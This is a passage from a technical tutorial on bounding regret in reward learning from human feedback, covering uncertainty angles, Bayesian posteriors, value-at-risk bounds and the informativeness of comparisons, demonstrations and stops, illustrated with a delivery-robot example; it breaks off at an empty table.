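The experiment avoids the problem by giving Rob-ReL the exact policies and transition probabilities. A simulated user, Alice, values driving past a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The task is to estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left, and the true difference is 0.39. From one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories, Rob-ReL bounded the difference between −0.62 and 1.02. Its estimate was 0.2, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary reward from the set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. The actual error was 0.19, but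 the guarantee is weak because the range includes both negative and positive values, so the six pieces of feedback do not determine which policy Alice prefers.

### A bound for any new task

All the bounds so far assume a known use, but a designer may not know which options the system will face. *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel, 2021) considers a decision-maker who has seen an expert's best choices in past problems and must now choose in a new one, where the options could be anything. One of its examples is a system that learns from a senior doctor's decisions which treatments to recommend, but may never find out whether the treatments worked.

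Their bound depends on the uncertainty angle α, the half-angle of the narrowest circular cone that contains the consistent set. The cone's axis is the set's central direction, c. Suppose the true weights have length 1 and no two options in the new task have feature vectors more than 1 apart. If α is less than 90°, choosing the best option under c gives a regret of at most sin α.

Besbes and colleagues prove this with a semidefinite program, but a few lines of geometry are enough. Let x be the option that is best under c, let x* be the one that is best under the true weights w, and let δ = Φ(x*) − Φ(x). The regret is w·δ. Since x is best under c, we know that c·δ ≤ 0. Let η be the angle between w and c, which is at most α, and write w = cos η c + sin η v, where v is a unit vector at right angles to c. Then

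w·δ = cos η (c·δ) + sin η (v·δ) ≤ 0 + sin η ≤ sin α

The first term is zero or negative because η is below 90°, and v·δ is at most 1 because neither vector is longer than 1. If α is 90° or more, the first step fails, leaving only the trivial bound w·δ ≤ 1.

No policy can guarantee regret below sin α for every consistent set with that angle. Suppose the consistent set fills its circular cone, and a task has two options whose feature vectors differ by a unit vector u at right angles to c. The weights cos α c + sin α u and cos α c − sin α u are both in the set. Each option is better by sin α under one of these weights, so the system may lose sin α whichever it picks.

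A set that does not fill its cone may allow a better guarantee than sin α. The argument also assumes that the system must pick one option outright. Tossing a fair coin between these two options would halve the worst-case average regret, so the proof does not establish how well a randomising policy could do.

With two features, every consistent set fills its cone, so the delivery robot's figures are exact. After "A over B", θ lies between 0° and 45°. The central direction and α are both 22.5°, and sin α is 0.38. A task with the options (0.383, 0) and (0, 0.924) attains this bound. A user at 0° loses 0.383 if the robot picks the second option, and a user at 45° loses the same amount if it picks the first. After the demonstration of C, α is 21.8° and sin α is 0.37, so the two kinds of feedback give almost the same worst-case guarantee for an arbitrary new task.

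If options can be more than 1 apart, the bound grows in proportion, which matters for long tasks. If the feature vector of each step has a length of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, two trajectories can be up to 20 apart, and the bound is 20 sin α. An angle of 3° still allows a regret of about 1.

The number of features also matters. If a designer knows only that no weight is negative, α is 45° with two features and 71.6° with ten (sin α = 0.95). If the weights can have either sign, a single comparison leaves a half-space, for which α is 90°. With fewer comparisons than features, some direction and its exact opposite are always both consistent, so α stays at 90° or more and the bound is no better than the trivial one.

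The theorem covers a single decision. Repeatedly acting on the central direction while learning from each outcome can fail in ways that are part of the problem of choosing which questions to ask.

### Finding the centre

In two dimensions the central direction bisects the wedge, but in higher dimensions it is hard to find. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) proves that even checking one candidate direction, by finding the consistent weights furthest from it, is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The furthest weights lie along an edge of the cone, and a cone with a moderate number of flat sides can have very many edges.

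The problem is easy when the cone has few edges. Besbes and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for cones with as many independent constraints as dimensions, which have only one edge per dimension. The method takes a unit vector along each edge and finds the shortest weighted average of these vectors, which points in the central direction.

For the general case, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues propose a different centre, the incenter, which is the direction furthest from the boundary of the consistent set. The incenter is the axis of the widest circular cone that fits inside the set, whereas the central direction is the axis of the narrowest cone around it. To find it, one looks for the shortest w such that

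w·ΔΦ ≥ ‖ΔΦ‖ for every difference vector ΔΦ from the feedback

and then rescales w to length 1. This is a convex problem, and it is tractable if each choice set is finite and the consistent set has some volume. For the demonstration of C, the difference vectors are (−0.3, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.3), both of length 0.762. The shortest solution is w = (1.904, 1.904), which points in the direction 45°, the same as the central direction.

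With three or more features, the two centres can differ. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues describe the central direction as robust to the worst true weights in the set, and the incenter as robust to small changes in the data, since each flat side of the cone comes from a piece of feedback. They suggest that noisy data are the more common problem in practice and report experiments in which the incenter performed better.

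Acting on the incenter gives a weaker guarantee on regret than acting on the central direction. It limits regret to the sine of the largest angle between the incenter and any consistent weights, as long as that angle is below 90°. The angle is never more than 2α, because the incenter and all consistent weights are within α of the central direction. It can approach 2α if the cone is narrow and tapers to a point at one end, since the incenter is then near the blunt end. For a very thin cone of this shape that is 20° long, the bound is sin 10° ≈ 0.17 for the central direction but nearly sin 20° ≈ 0.34 for the incenter.

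### One menu or every menu

Guarantees for a known set of options can be far stronger than guarantees that must cover any task, as the delivery robot shows:

| Feedback | Minimax regret among A, B and C | The same, with randomising | Uncertainty angle | Bound for any new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 (C) | 0.30 | 45° | 0.71 |
| A over B | 0.283 (A) | 0.146 | 22.5° | 0.38 |
| Demonstration of C | 0 (C) | 0 | 21.8° | 0.37 |
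| Both | 0 (C) | 0 | 10.9° | 0.19 |

Once the robot has seen the demonstration, the answer "A over B" does not help it choose among the three behaviours, but it halves the bound on regret for new tasks.

Zilberstein and colleagues asked people how a system for allocating donor hearts should trade off six outcomes, such as years of life gained and waiting-list survival. They note that methods based on regret usually aim to select a good alternative from a fixed set. They wanted weights for the six outcomes that would remain usable as donor supply, patients and clinical practice changed which outcomes were achievable, so they set a target for the error in the weights rather than for regret.

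In one special case, a bound on regret also bounds this error. Zilberstein and colleagues ask about hypothetical outcomes, represented by all vectors of length 1 with no negative entries. If the true weights u* also have length 1, the best outcome on this menu is u* itself, with a value of 1. Choosing the outcome û has a regret of

1 − û·u* = ‖û − u*‖² / 2

because ‖û − u*‖² = 2 − 2û·u* for unit vectors. A regret of at most ε²/2 on this menu therefore means a weight error of at most ε. Their target of ε = 0.05 corresponds to a regret of just 0.00125.

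The formula also implies that low regret on this menu does not guarantee accurate weights. A regret of 0.05 allows a weight error of 0.32, or an angle of 18°. On a new task with options up to 1 apart, an error of that size could lead to a regret of 0.31. The same error can lead to different regrets because the menus have different shapes. When the options form a smooth curve, slightly wrong weights lead to a slightly different option that is nearly as good. If there are only two options, slightly wrong weights can switch the choice to the other option. A menu of a few well-separated options can also produce no regret even when the weights are wrong. For example, if the robot plans with θ = 45° after the demonstration, its weight error could be as large as 0.38, but it would still choose the best of A, B and C.

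The target also affects how to read comparisons between methods. In simulations with six features and 20 random users, Zilberstein and colleagues' method reached a given weight error with fewer questions than Boutilier's minimax-regret approach. This supports using their method to learn reusable weights, but it does not show which method needs fewer questions to pick well from a fixed menu, where large weight errors may do no harm.

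## Noisy feedback, posteriors and probabilistic bounds

Answers from a user with finite β rule out no weights, so feedback doesn't change the worst case over all possible weights. The delivery robot's behaviour A can still lose 1 and C can still lose 0.30, however many answers the user gives. Feedback changes only how probable each angle is. Getting a bound that improves with feedback requires leaving out some improbable weights and stating their total probability.

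One option is to choose a credible set, a set of weights that holds, say, 95% of the posterior, and calculate the worst-case regret over that set. Another is to calculate a policy's regret under every w and take the 95% value at risk. For any single policy, the value at risk is at most the worst-case regret over the credible set, because it leaves out the weights that are worst for that policy. A credible set leaves out the same weights for every policy, so its bounds hold for all policies at once with 95% posterior probability.

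### The posterior for mixed feedback

Bayes' rule combines feedback of any type by multiplication. If the user has made choices c₁, …, cₙ, the posterior is

P(w | c₁, …, cₙ) = P(w) × P(c₁ | w) × … × P(cₙ | w) / Z

where P(w) is the prior and Z makes the total probability 1. Each factor P(cᵢ | w) comes from the choice model, with the choice set, grounding function and β that suit that piece of feedback. The product assumes that the user's errors are independent once w is known. A user who misreads the same display ten times breaks this assumption, and the posterior then becomes too confident.

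*MAVRL* (2026) applies this approach to comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops, with a separate probability model for each. These models determine the balance between feedback types, so designers don't need to set it by hand, as they would if they added up a separate training loss for each type. In the choice model, for example, raising β for comparisons makes each comparison count for more relative to a stop.

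Demonstrations are the awkward case, because the choice model needs a sum over every trajectory the user could have shown. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by treating each action as a separate choice. In the version that Brown and Niekum use in their 2017 paper on performance bounds, the probability of action a in state s is

P(a | s, w) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

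where the sum runs over the available actions b, and Q(s, a) is the highest expected discounted reward that anyone could still collect after taking action a in state s, given w. The sum is now short, but finding Q means solving a planning problem for every candidate w. The formula also works with fragments of demonstrations, even unconnected pairs of states and actions.

Brown and Niekum kept each state-action pair only once, because they found that actions which occur very often in the demonstrations could distort the result. This departs from the formula, since under the model each repetition is further evidence.

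### One noisy comparison

Suppose the delivery robot's designer starts with a uniform prior on θ from 0° to 90°, and the user, with β = 5, chooses A over B. The probability of this answer is

P(A over B | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−5(cos θ − sin θ)))

which is 99.3% at 0°, 86% at 30°, 50% at 45°, 14% at 60° and 0.7% at 90°. Because the prior is uniform, the posterior density is proportional to these numbers. About 12.7% of the posterior lies above 45°, the region that the same answer from an error-free user would have excluded.

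A's regret never falls as θ rises, and 5% of the posterior lies above 54.6°, so A's 95% value at risk is its regret at that angle, 0.397. C's regret is highest at the two ends of the range, and its 95% value at risk is 0.272. The table compares this user with an error-free user who gives the same answer.

| Regret after "A over B" | A, error-free user | C, error-free user | A, β = 5 | C, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
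| Worst case | 0.283 | 0.300 | 1.000 | 0.300 |
| Average over the worst 5% | 0.269 | 0.286 | 0.51 | 0.286 |
| 95% value at risk | 0.255 | 0.272 | 0.397 | 0.272 |
| Average | 0.069 | 0.078 | 0.099 | 0.078 |

By every measure, A is slightly better if the user never errs, and C is better if β = 5. Allowing for mistakes changes both which behaviour is safer and how strong a guarantee the robot can have.

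C's figures are the same for both users and unchanged from before any feedback. C does equally well on speed and care, so its regret at any angle equals its regret at the mirror-image angle across 45°. The answer "A over B" only moves probability from each angle above 45° to its mirror image below.

The safer choice can change again with more evidence. After a second, independent answer of "A over B", only 4.3% of the posterior remains above 45°, and A's value at risk drops to 0.271, just below C's 0.277.

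The prior also matters, and a "uniform" prior can be defined in more than one way. If the designer assumes that the weights sum to 1 and spreads the prior evenly over the share that goes to care, the first answer leaves a value at risk of 0.38 for A and 0.28 for C (with w still rescaled to length 1 when measuring regret). Here the choice of uniform prior makes little difference. Ramachandran and Amir suggest other priors for other problems, such as one concentrated near zero when most states probably have no reward.

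Jeon and colleagues note that computing the full posterior is often intractable, so many systems instead use the single reward that makes the feedback most probable. In this example that reward is θ = 0°, where A is best. The posterior mean of w is (0.870, 0.403), which points at 24.8°, where C is best. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean because these posteriors typically have several peaks, so the highest one may not be representative.

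### Drawing rewards from the posterior

With two features, one can compute the posterior by evaluating it at many angles. Eight or more features would require too many points, so the usual substitute is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the possible weights that spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

Ramachandran and Amir's version, PolicyWalk, starts from a random reward and proposes a small random change. If the new reward has a higher posterior density, the walk moves there. If it has half the density, the walk moves there with probability one half and otherwise stays put. The rule uses only the ratio of the two densities, so Z cancels and does not have to be computed. PolicyWalk also stores the best policy for the current reward. A small change in reward usually leaves that policy optimal or nearly so, so PolicyWalk does not have to plan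 from scratch at each step.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior and N states, the walk gets within ε of the posterior in about N² log(1/ε) steps if the rewards are at most a constant times 1/N. They consider this condition harmless because one can rescale the rewards afterwards. But β and the reward enter the formula only as a product, so shrinking the rewards at a fixed β describes a less reliable expert. Keeping the expert equally reliable requires raising β in proportion to N, and the bound on the number of steps then grows exponentially with N.

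Speed is also a problem in practice. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a walk with large random jumps rejects most of them, while one with small jumps produces long runs of nearly identical rewards. Its ValueWalk method uses the slope of the posterior density to propose distant rewards that are still probable. The method also walks mainly through action values and converts these into rewards, which is faster than planning for each new reward.

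*MAVRL* uses another alternative, variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a different variational method gave uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing questions. Such errors matter for bounds on regret because a value at risk depends on the tail of the posterior, which a fitted distribution can get wrong even when it matches the centre well.

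### From sampled rewards to a bound

Brown and Niekum's algorithm bounds the value at risk of any policy π, whether it was learned from the demonstrations or written by hand.

1. Draw N reward weights w₁, …, w_N from the posterior, each scaled so that the absolute values sum to 1.
2. For each one, compute the regret of π, which is the value of the best policy under wᵢ minus wᵢ·Φ(π).
3. Sort the N regrets from smallest to largest.
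4. Return the k-th value, with k chosen so that it is at least the true value at risk with confidence 1 − δ.

The second step adds little computation because the sampler has already computed the value of the best policy for each wᵢ, and Φ(π) needs to be computed only once (Brown, 2020, *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

The fourth step allows for the luck of the draw. With N = 1000, the 950th regret is a natural estimate of the 95% value at risk, but it is too low about half the time. Each draw falls below the true value at risk with probability α = 0.95, so the number of draws that do so follows a binomial distribution with mean Nα = 950 and standard deviation √(Nα(1 − α)) = 6.89. Brown and Niekum approximate this by a normal distribution and take

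k = ⌈Nα + z √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉

where z is 1.645 for δ = 0.05, and the brackets mean rounding up. This gives 950 + 11.34 − 0.5 = 960.84, so the algorithm returns the 961st value.

The exact calculation differs slightly. As Brown shows, the j-th value exceeds the value at risk if at most j − 1 of the draws fall below the value at risk. This gives a confidence of 94.0% for the 961st value and 95.6% for the 962nd, so at least 95% confidence requires the 962nd. For the delivery robot's behaviour A, either index gives a bound of about 0.42, compared with a true value at risk of 0.397.

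If N is too small, even the largest sampled regret is not a 95% confidence bound on the 95% value at risk. All N draws fall below the value at risk with probability 0.95^N, which first drops below 5% at N = 59. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* thins its 200 draws to 50 to reduce the correlation between them. Fifty draws may be enough to choose questions, which is the paper's purpose, but they are too few for this bound.

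The two percentages describe different kinds of uncertainty. δ covers sampling error, which more computing reduces. With N = 100,000, k is 95,113 and the bound for A is very close to 0.397. α covers uncertainty about the user's reward, which a longer random walk does not reduce. Only more feedback or stronger assumptions can lower the value at risk.

The formula for k also assumes independent draws, which a random walk does not produce. Brown and Niekum ran their walk for 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th after that, which left 495 rewards. Thinning the draws this way makes them closer to independent, but it does not help if the walk has missed a region of probable rewards, which is a real risk when the posterior has several peaks.

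### A worst-case rival from feature counts

Brown and Niekum compare their bound with a simpler one that needs no posterior. If the demonstrator is optimal, the regret of π is

w·[Φ(demonstrator) − Φ(π)]

Suppose the absolute values of the weights sum to 1. The largest value this expression can take, over all such w, comes from putting the whole weight on the feature where the two average feature vectors differ most, with whichever sign makes the product positive. Regret is therefore at most

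max over features i of |Φᵢ(demonstrator) − Φᵢ(π)|

This is never larger than the Euclidean distance between the two vectors, which Abbeel and Ng used as their bound.

The feature-count bound is valid only if the demonstrator is optimal and there are enough demonstrations to estimate their average feature vector accurately. Fragments of demonstrations can't be used for this estimate. The bound also leaves out much of the information in a demonstration. When the delivery robot's user demonstrates C, the feature vectors of C and A differ by (−0.3, 0.7), so the bound on A's regret is 0.7. A regret of 0.7 would require the weights (0, 1), but a user with those weights would have demonstrated B. Among weights that sum to 1 and fit the demonstration, A's regret is highest at (0.3, 0.7), where it is 0.4.

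### Tests on grids and roads

Brown and Niekum tested the bounds on 200 random 9 × 9 grid worlds, each with eight types of terrain. Moves went in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise, and γ was 0.9. In each world they drew random weights for the terrain types, computed the best policy and recorded 100-step demonstrations of it. Because the demonstrations were perfect, they set β to 100.

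The feature-count bound was always at least as large as the true regret. The value-at-risk bounds were nearly as reliable and much tighter. Brown and Niekum also corrupted the optimal policy in up to 64 of the 81 cells and bounded the regret of the result. With one demonstration, the bounds failed more often as the policy got worse, except for the 99% value-at-risk bound. With nine demonstrations, the bounds still held in more than 95% of worlds for the most corrupted policy.

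Brown and Niekum also compared their method with an earlier Hoeffding-style bound by Syed and Schapire. This kind of bound limits how much an average of independent samples is likely to differ from its true mean, and here the samples are the demonstrated feature vectors. Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm produced the policy, and all the figures are at 95% confidence.

| Demonstrations | Bound on 95% value at risk | Bound on 99% value at risk | Hoeffding-style bound |
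|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 47.53 |

On average, the 95% value-at-risk bound was at least as large as the true regret in 98% of trials. The Hoeffding-style bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

In these worlds, no policy can lose more than 10, because each cell has one terrain type, which keeps every discounted feature count between 0 and 1/(1 − γ) = 10, and the weights' absolute values sum to 1. A bound of 142.59 is therefore correct but uninformative, as is the value of about 102 that the paper's printed formula gives for the stated settings. At the published rate, the Hoeffding-style bound would need just over 200 demonstrations to drop below 10.

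The bounds differ partly because they make different assumptions. The Hoeffding-style bound holds for every possible w and uses neither a prior nor β. The posterior bound gets much of its strength from both, and the experiment suited it because Brown and Niekum drew the true weights from the range over which their prior was uniform. The results show that the sampling works and that the posterior bound is tight when the prior is right. They are much weaker evidence about people, whose preferences don't come from a known distribution. A badly chosen β can also make the posterior bound fail.

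The driving task had no true reward to compare against, so Brown and Niekum tested whether the bounds ranked policies sensibly. A simulated car travels faster than the traffic on a three-lane highway and can leave the road. The reward features record which lane the car is in and whether it has hit another car. The only evidence was one 100-step demonstration that avoided collisions and changed lanes at random. They used the bounds to rank three policies: one that drives safely and prefers the right lane, one that stays on the road but ignores other cars, and one that tries to hit other cars.

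| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | Bound on 95% value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

Only the posterior bound ranked the policies correctly. The feature-count bound put the safe policy last because that policy spends far more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did. Lane features are active at every step, whereas collisions are rare, so the largest difference in feature counts was in the lane features. The posterior bound used the demonstrator's individual actions, which make a strong preference for particular lanes improbable and a dislike of collisions probable. The margin between the best two policies was modest, and the figures are averages over 20 runs.

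### What the probability refers to

A 95% value at risk of 0.397 means that someone who accepts the prior and the choice model should be 95% sure that the user's regret is at most 0.397. It does not mean that the bound holds 95% of the time for each user.

Suppose a delivery robot always does A and reports its exact 95% value at risk after one comparison between A and B. A user at 55° loses 0.401. With β = 5, this user answers "A over B" 23% of the time, and the robot then reports 0.397, which is less than the user's loss. Otherwise the user answers "B over A", and the robot reports 0.96, which is more than the loss. The bound therefore fails 23% of the time for this user, but never for a user at 30°, who loses only 0.090.

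The failure rate is 5% when averaged over users who are spread evenly between 0° and 90° and whose errors follow the model exactly. If most real users are near 55°, it will be much higher. A designer who wants a rate that holds across real users needs a prior close to their actual distribution.

In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) state the same kind of guarantee in terms from learning theory. They call a policy "probably approximately correct" if its regret is at most ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. This is equivalent to a value at risk of at most ε at the level 1 − δ. Their δ limits the posterior probability that regret exceeds ε, whereas Brown and Niekum's δ is the probability of sampling error. Bajgar and colleagues prove that a learner who chooses suitable questions can expect to reach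 any such target after finitely many noisy demonstrations. Finite β therefore rules out certainty, but still allows an arbitrarily small bound on regret at any chosen probability below 1.

### Choosing a policy with less risk

A designer can also use the bound to improve a policy. Brown and Niekum give a small example on a grid with white and red cells and a goal in the centre. A single demonstration shows that red is worse than white, but not by how much. The robot must also act from a second starting cell. Under the most probable reward, red is only slightly worse than white, so the policy for that reward crosses red cells.

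Brown and Niekum improve this policy by hill climbing. At each step they try changing the action in each cell separately, keep the change that lowers the 99% value at risk the most, and stop when no change lowers it. The resulting policy goes around the red cells, which protects the user in case red is very bad.

Hill climbing can get stuck at a policy that no single change improves, although a combination of changes would. There is no efficient general remedy, because minimising the value at risk is NP-hard, as Brown and colleagues note in their work on Bayesian robust optimisation. Using the draws to choose a policy also undermines the confidence level 1 − δ, which applies to a policy fixed beforehand. A policy chosen for its low regret on one set of sampled rewards tends to look better on that set than it is. Evaluating the final policy on fresh draws solves this problem.

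Brown and colleagues minimise the conditional value at risk instead, which is the average over the worst 5% of cases when α = 0.95. For N sampled rewards with losses L₁, …, L_N, it equals

min over σ of [σ + (1/((1 − α)N)) × Σ max(0, Lᵢ − σ)]

The best σ is essentially the value at risk, and the sum adds the average excess beyond it. The expression is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

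It also fits into a linear program. The program's variables are the expected discounted number of times the robot will take each action in each state. Linear constraints match arrivals at each state with departures. The policy's reward and each loss Lᵢ are linear functions of these numbers. Dividing the numbers for each state by their total gives the policy's probability of taking each action there. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

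Their full objective is a weighted average of expected performance, with weight λ, and conditional value at risk, with weight 1 − λ. The delivery robot illustrates the trade-off. After the noisy answer "A over B", C has the lowest average regret, 0.078, and its regret in the worst 5% of cases averages 0.286. If the robot does A with probability 0.3 and C otherwise, the average rises to 0.085, but the average over the worst 5% drops to 0.22. Most of C's bad cases are users who care almost only about speed, and the occasional A helps them. (These figures average over the robot's random choice as well.)

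Brown and colleagues first tried the method with a prior alone, on a factory that must decide when to replace machine parts. Replacement is expensive, while doing nothing has a low expected cost but a small chance of a very high one, especially for old machines. The best policy with λ = 1 never replaced anything. With λ = 0, it always replaced parts in the oldest of four stages and sometimes in the two stages before. Intermediate values of λ gave policies with slightly lower expected performance and much lower risk.

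They then used a demonstration on another grid of red and white cells, which again left the penalty for red unclear. The most cautious policy depended on how they measured loss. When they compared each policy with the demonstrator, it avoided red altogether, because the demonstrator had stayed on white and entering red would compare very badly under any reward that heavily penalized it. When they used total reward alone, the most cautious policy took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells might carry a penalty too and the longer route crosses more of them.

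Besides these two losses, the method can minimise regret relative to the best policy. The loss stays linear because the best policy's value is a fixed number for each sampled reward. Comparing with the demonstrator makes more sense when the demonstrator is known to be competent.

Both versions did better than two older methods, one that plans for the worst case and one that ignores risk. Brown and colleagues scored all the policies on the same posterior they had used to optimise their own, so the comparison shows that the method achieves its stated goal, but not whether a real user would be better off. They acknowledge that the method does not guarantee safety, because the policy is robust only to the uncertainty in the posterior.

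*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), which improves the policy in small steps along a gradient, explains how a robust policy can do better than the demonstrator. Where some states are very likely good or bad under the posterior, the policy can seek or avoid them more consistently than the demonstrator did. Staying close to the demonstrator hedges the risk where the posterior leaves this uncertain. The paper also shows that the entropic risk measure can replace the conditional value at risk. The entropic measure averages exponentials of the loss, so large losses dominate, and it has the practical advantage of being differentiable everywhere.

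## How informative each type of feedback is

A designer who wants a tighter bound on regret can collect more feedback, but must first choose which type. Larian and colleagues measure how informative comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops are by the volume of the consistent set each leaves, assuming the user never errs. In a small gridworld with two features, unlimited comparisons leave the smallest set, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. With only five queries of each type, demonstrations leave the smallest set and comparisons the second smallest.

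### With unlimited feedback

Larian and colleagues prove part of the unlimited-data order in general, showing that comparisons leave a smaller set of possible weights than demonstrations, corrections or stops do. Every constraint from those three types ranks one trajectory against another, and a user who can compare any two trajectories could have given that ranking directly. Weights that satisfy every comparison therefore satisfy every constraint from the other types too, so the comparison set lies inside each of the other sets.

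The proofs that comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of weights assume non-redundancy: at least one of the user's true rankings does not follow from the other type's constraints, and the weights that violate this ranking have positive volume. A demonstration never compares two suboptimal trajectories with each other, so the ranking that it misses is usually between two of these. In the delivery robot example, the comparison "A over B" halves the range that a demonstration of C leaves. Corrections only rank trajectories with the same start, so for them the assumption requires at least two starting states. If every trajectory starts in the same state, corrections can express every comparison, and the two types leave the same set.

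Stops are weaker because, as Larian and colleagues prove, a stop constrains only the features that occur on the stopped trajectory. The difference vector for a stop contains only the steps from the halt onwards. For example, stopping a robot whose path crosses lava and a rug cannot reveal anything about how much the user minds wet floors, but comparing that path with one across a wet floor can. Stops on many trajectories can together cover every feature, so proving that stops leave a larger set also requires the non-redundancy assumption to rule that case out.

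The argument also requires that the user can compare halted trajectories, even if the robot could not normally stand still, and can report ties, which the paper's definition of the comparison set omits. If θ is 23.2°, A and C are equally good, and demonstrating both determines θ exactly. Without ties, the user could report only that A and C are each better than B, which would leave every θ from 0° to 45° possible.

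The rest of the order comes from a plot of a single gridworld, but half of it holds more generally. Under Larian and colleagues' definition, a correction can replace a trajectory with any better one from the same start, including the best. Unlimited corrections can therefore reproduce every constraint from a demonstration, so they never leave a larger set of possible preferences than demonstrations do.

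Stops can be more informative than demonstrations. Suppose two equally long routes lead to a goal and one of them crosses a lava cell. Demonstrations show that the user dislikes lava and likes the goal, but not how the two compare, because the user can always avoid the lava without taking a longer route. If the user stops a robot just before it takes the lava route, the harm of the lava must be at least 90% of the benefit of the goal (with γ = 0.9, as before). Other stops, and times when the user lets the robot continue, can also show that the user likes the goal and dislikes lava. In this layout, unlimited stops therefore leave a smaller set of possible preferences than unlimited demonstrations.

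Random outcomes can also reverse which is more informative, comparisons or demonstrations. Larian and colleagues describe a demonstration as the best trajectory from its starting state, which is accurate when each action has only one possible outcome, as in their experiments. When outcomes are random, a demonstrator chooses between averages of trajectories. Suppose the delivery robot can either do a new behaviour D, with features (0.6, 0.3), or take a job that is equally likely to require A or B. The user at 30° values D at 0.670 and the random job at 0.683, so takes the job.

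| Feedback | Range of θ | Minimax regret between D and the random job |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons of A, B and D | 0° to 40.6° | 0.054 |
| One demonstration of taking the job | 26.6° to 90° | 0 |
| Both | 26.6° to 40.6° | 0 |

The comparisons establish that the user prefers A to D and D to B, but not whether they prefer D to an even chance of A or B. Skalse and colleagues make the more general point that the order revealed by noiseless comparisons may not be enough to find the best policy in an environment with random outcomes. Asking the user to compare policies, or lotteries over trajectories, would solve this problem.

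In this example, neither range contains the other. Skalse and colleagues call such sources of feedback incomparable, and prove that combining two of them always leaves less ambiguity than either alone. They caution that most sources seem to have similar ambiguities within a single environment, which limits how much combining them can help.

### With a few queries

Real users give a limited number of answers, so Larian and colleagues drew between 1 and 20 random pieces of feedback of each type in the same gridworld. They repeated this 100 times for each number of pieces and measured what share of the possible weights remained.

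Demonstrations left the smallest share of possible weights at every budget. One demonstration left a narrow wedge around the true weights, and further ones hardly changed it. Comparisons left a wide wedge at first, but it shrank steadily and was nearly as small as the demonstrations' wedge from about 15 queries. Corrections and stops soon levelled off, with stops leaving the most. The volume curves for comparisons and demonstrations do not cross within 20 queries. Larian and colleagues write that comparisons overtake demonstrations as the budget grows, but this is a prediction from the unlimited-budget case.

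The shapes of these curves follow from the number and variety of the constraints. A demonstration that visits five states with four actions each gives 15 inequalities, whereas a comparison gives one. In two dimensions, if the boundaries of random comparisons were equally likely to point in any direction, an average of 1/(n + 1) of all directions would remain consistent with the answers after n comparisons: half after one, a sixth after five and about 5% after 20. This set would keep shrinking as long as new comparisons in the environment had boundaries in new directions. Demonstrations stop helping once they show the best action in every state.

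In the delivery robot example, comparisons become more informative than demonstrations much sooner. One demonstration of C leaves a range 43.6° wide, and repeating it doesn't narrow the range. One comparison, picked at random from the three possible ones, leaves a range 59.5° wide on average. Two different comparisons leave 36.8° on average, and all three leave 21.8°.

Counting queries favours demonstrations, because recording a whole trajectory usually takes more effort than picking one of two options. If a demonstration takes as long as ten comparisons, a fair test would weigh one demonstration against ten comparisons. The number of inequalities a piece of feedback gives also depends on the assumed choice set. In Larian and colleagues' model, a stop gives one inequality. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) assume that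 the user sees the whole planned trajectory and picks the best moment to stop. If the user makes no errors, a stop then gives one inequality for every other moment they could have picked.

### When the user makes mistakes

With a finite β, no answer excludes any weights, so the volume of the consistent set never changes. The usual replacement for volume is the entropy of the posterior, which measures how spread out the posterior is. For candidate users with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits. Four equally probable candidates give an entropy of 2 bits, and certainty about one candidate gives 0. A query's information gain is how much it is expected to lower the entropy.

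Ghosal and colleagues computed the information gain of the best available query of each type in a 10 × 10 gridworld with tiles of four colours, assuming the same β for every type. Demonstrations gave the most information when β was high, as one might expect, since each demonstration is a choice among many trajectories. When β was low, comparisons gave more information than demonstrations.

To explain this, Ghosal and colleagues built a small artificial environment. One can think of each candidate user as being for or against one of N issues, which makes 2N candidates. Each issue has one extreme option and K moderate options on each side. An extreme option is worth R₁ to a user on its side of the issue and −R₁ to a user on the other side. A moderate option is likewise worth R₂ or −R₂. Any option on another issue is worth R₃ to the user, whichever side the option is on, and R₁ > R₂ > R₃ > 0.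 A demonstration is a choice from all the options. For comparisons, they consider only a choice between the two extreme options on one issue.

In a demonstration, a user with a low β picks almost at random, and most of the options are moderate ones that reveal little. A comparison removes the moderate options, so the user's choice can reveal more. But the robot does not know which issue matters to the user, and has only a 1/N chance of asking about the right one. If it asks about a wrong one, the user is indifferent and answers at random. As β rises, a user giving a demonstration becomes more likely to pick the extreme option on the right side of the right issue, which nearly identifies their preferences. In Ghosal and colleagues' plot, the expected entropy after a demonstration drops below that after a comparison at around β = 1.

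In an example with N = 2, K = 10, R₁ = 2, R₂ = 1 and R₃ = 0.5, there are 44 options, only four of them extreme, and the prior entropy is 2 bits.

| β | Gain from a demonstration | Gain from a comparison on one issue | Gain from the best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
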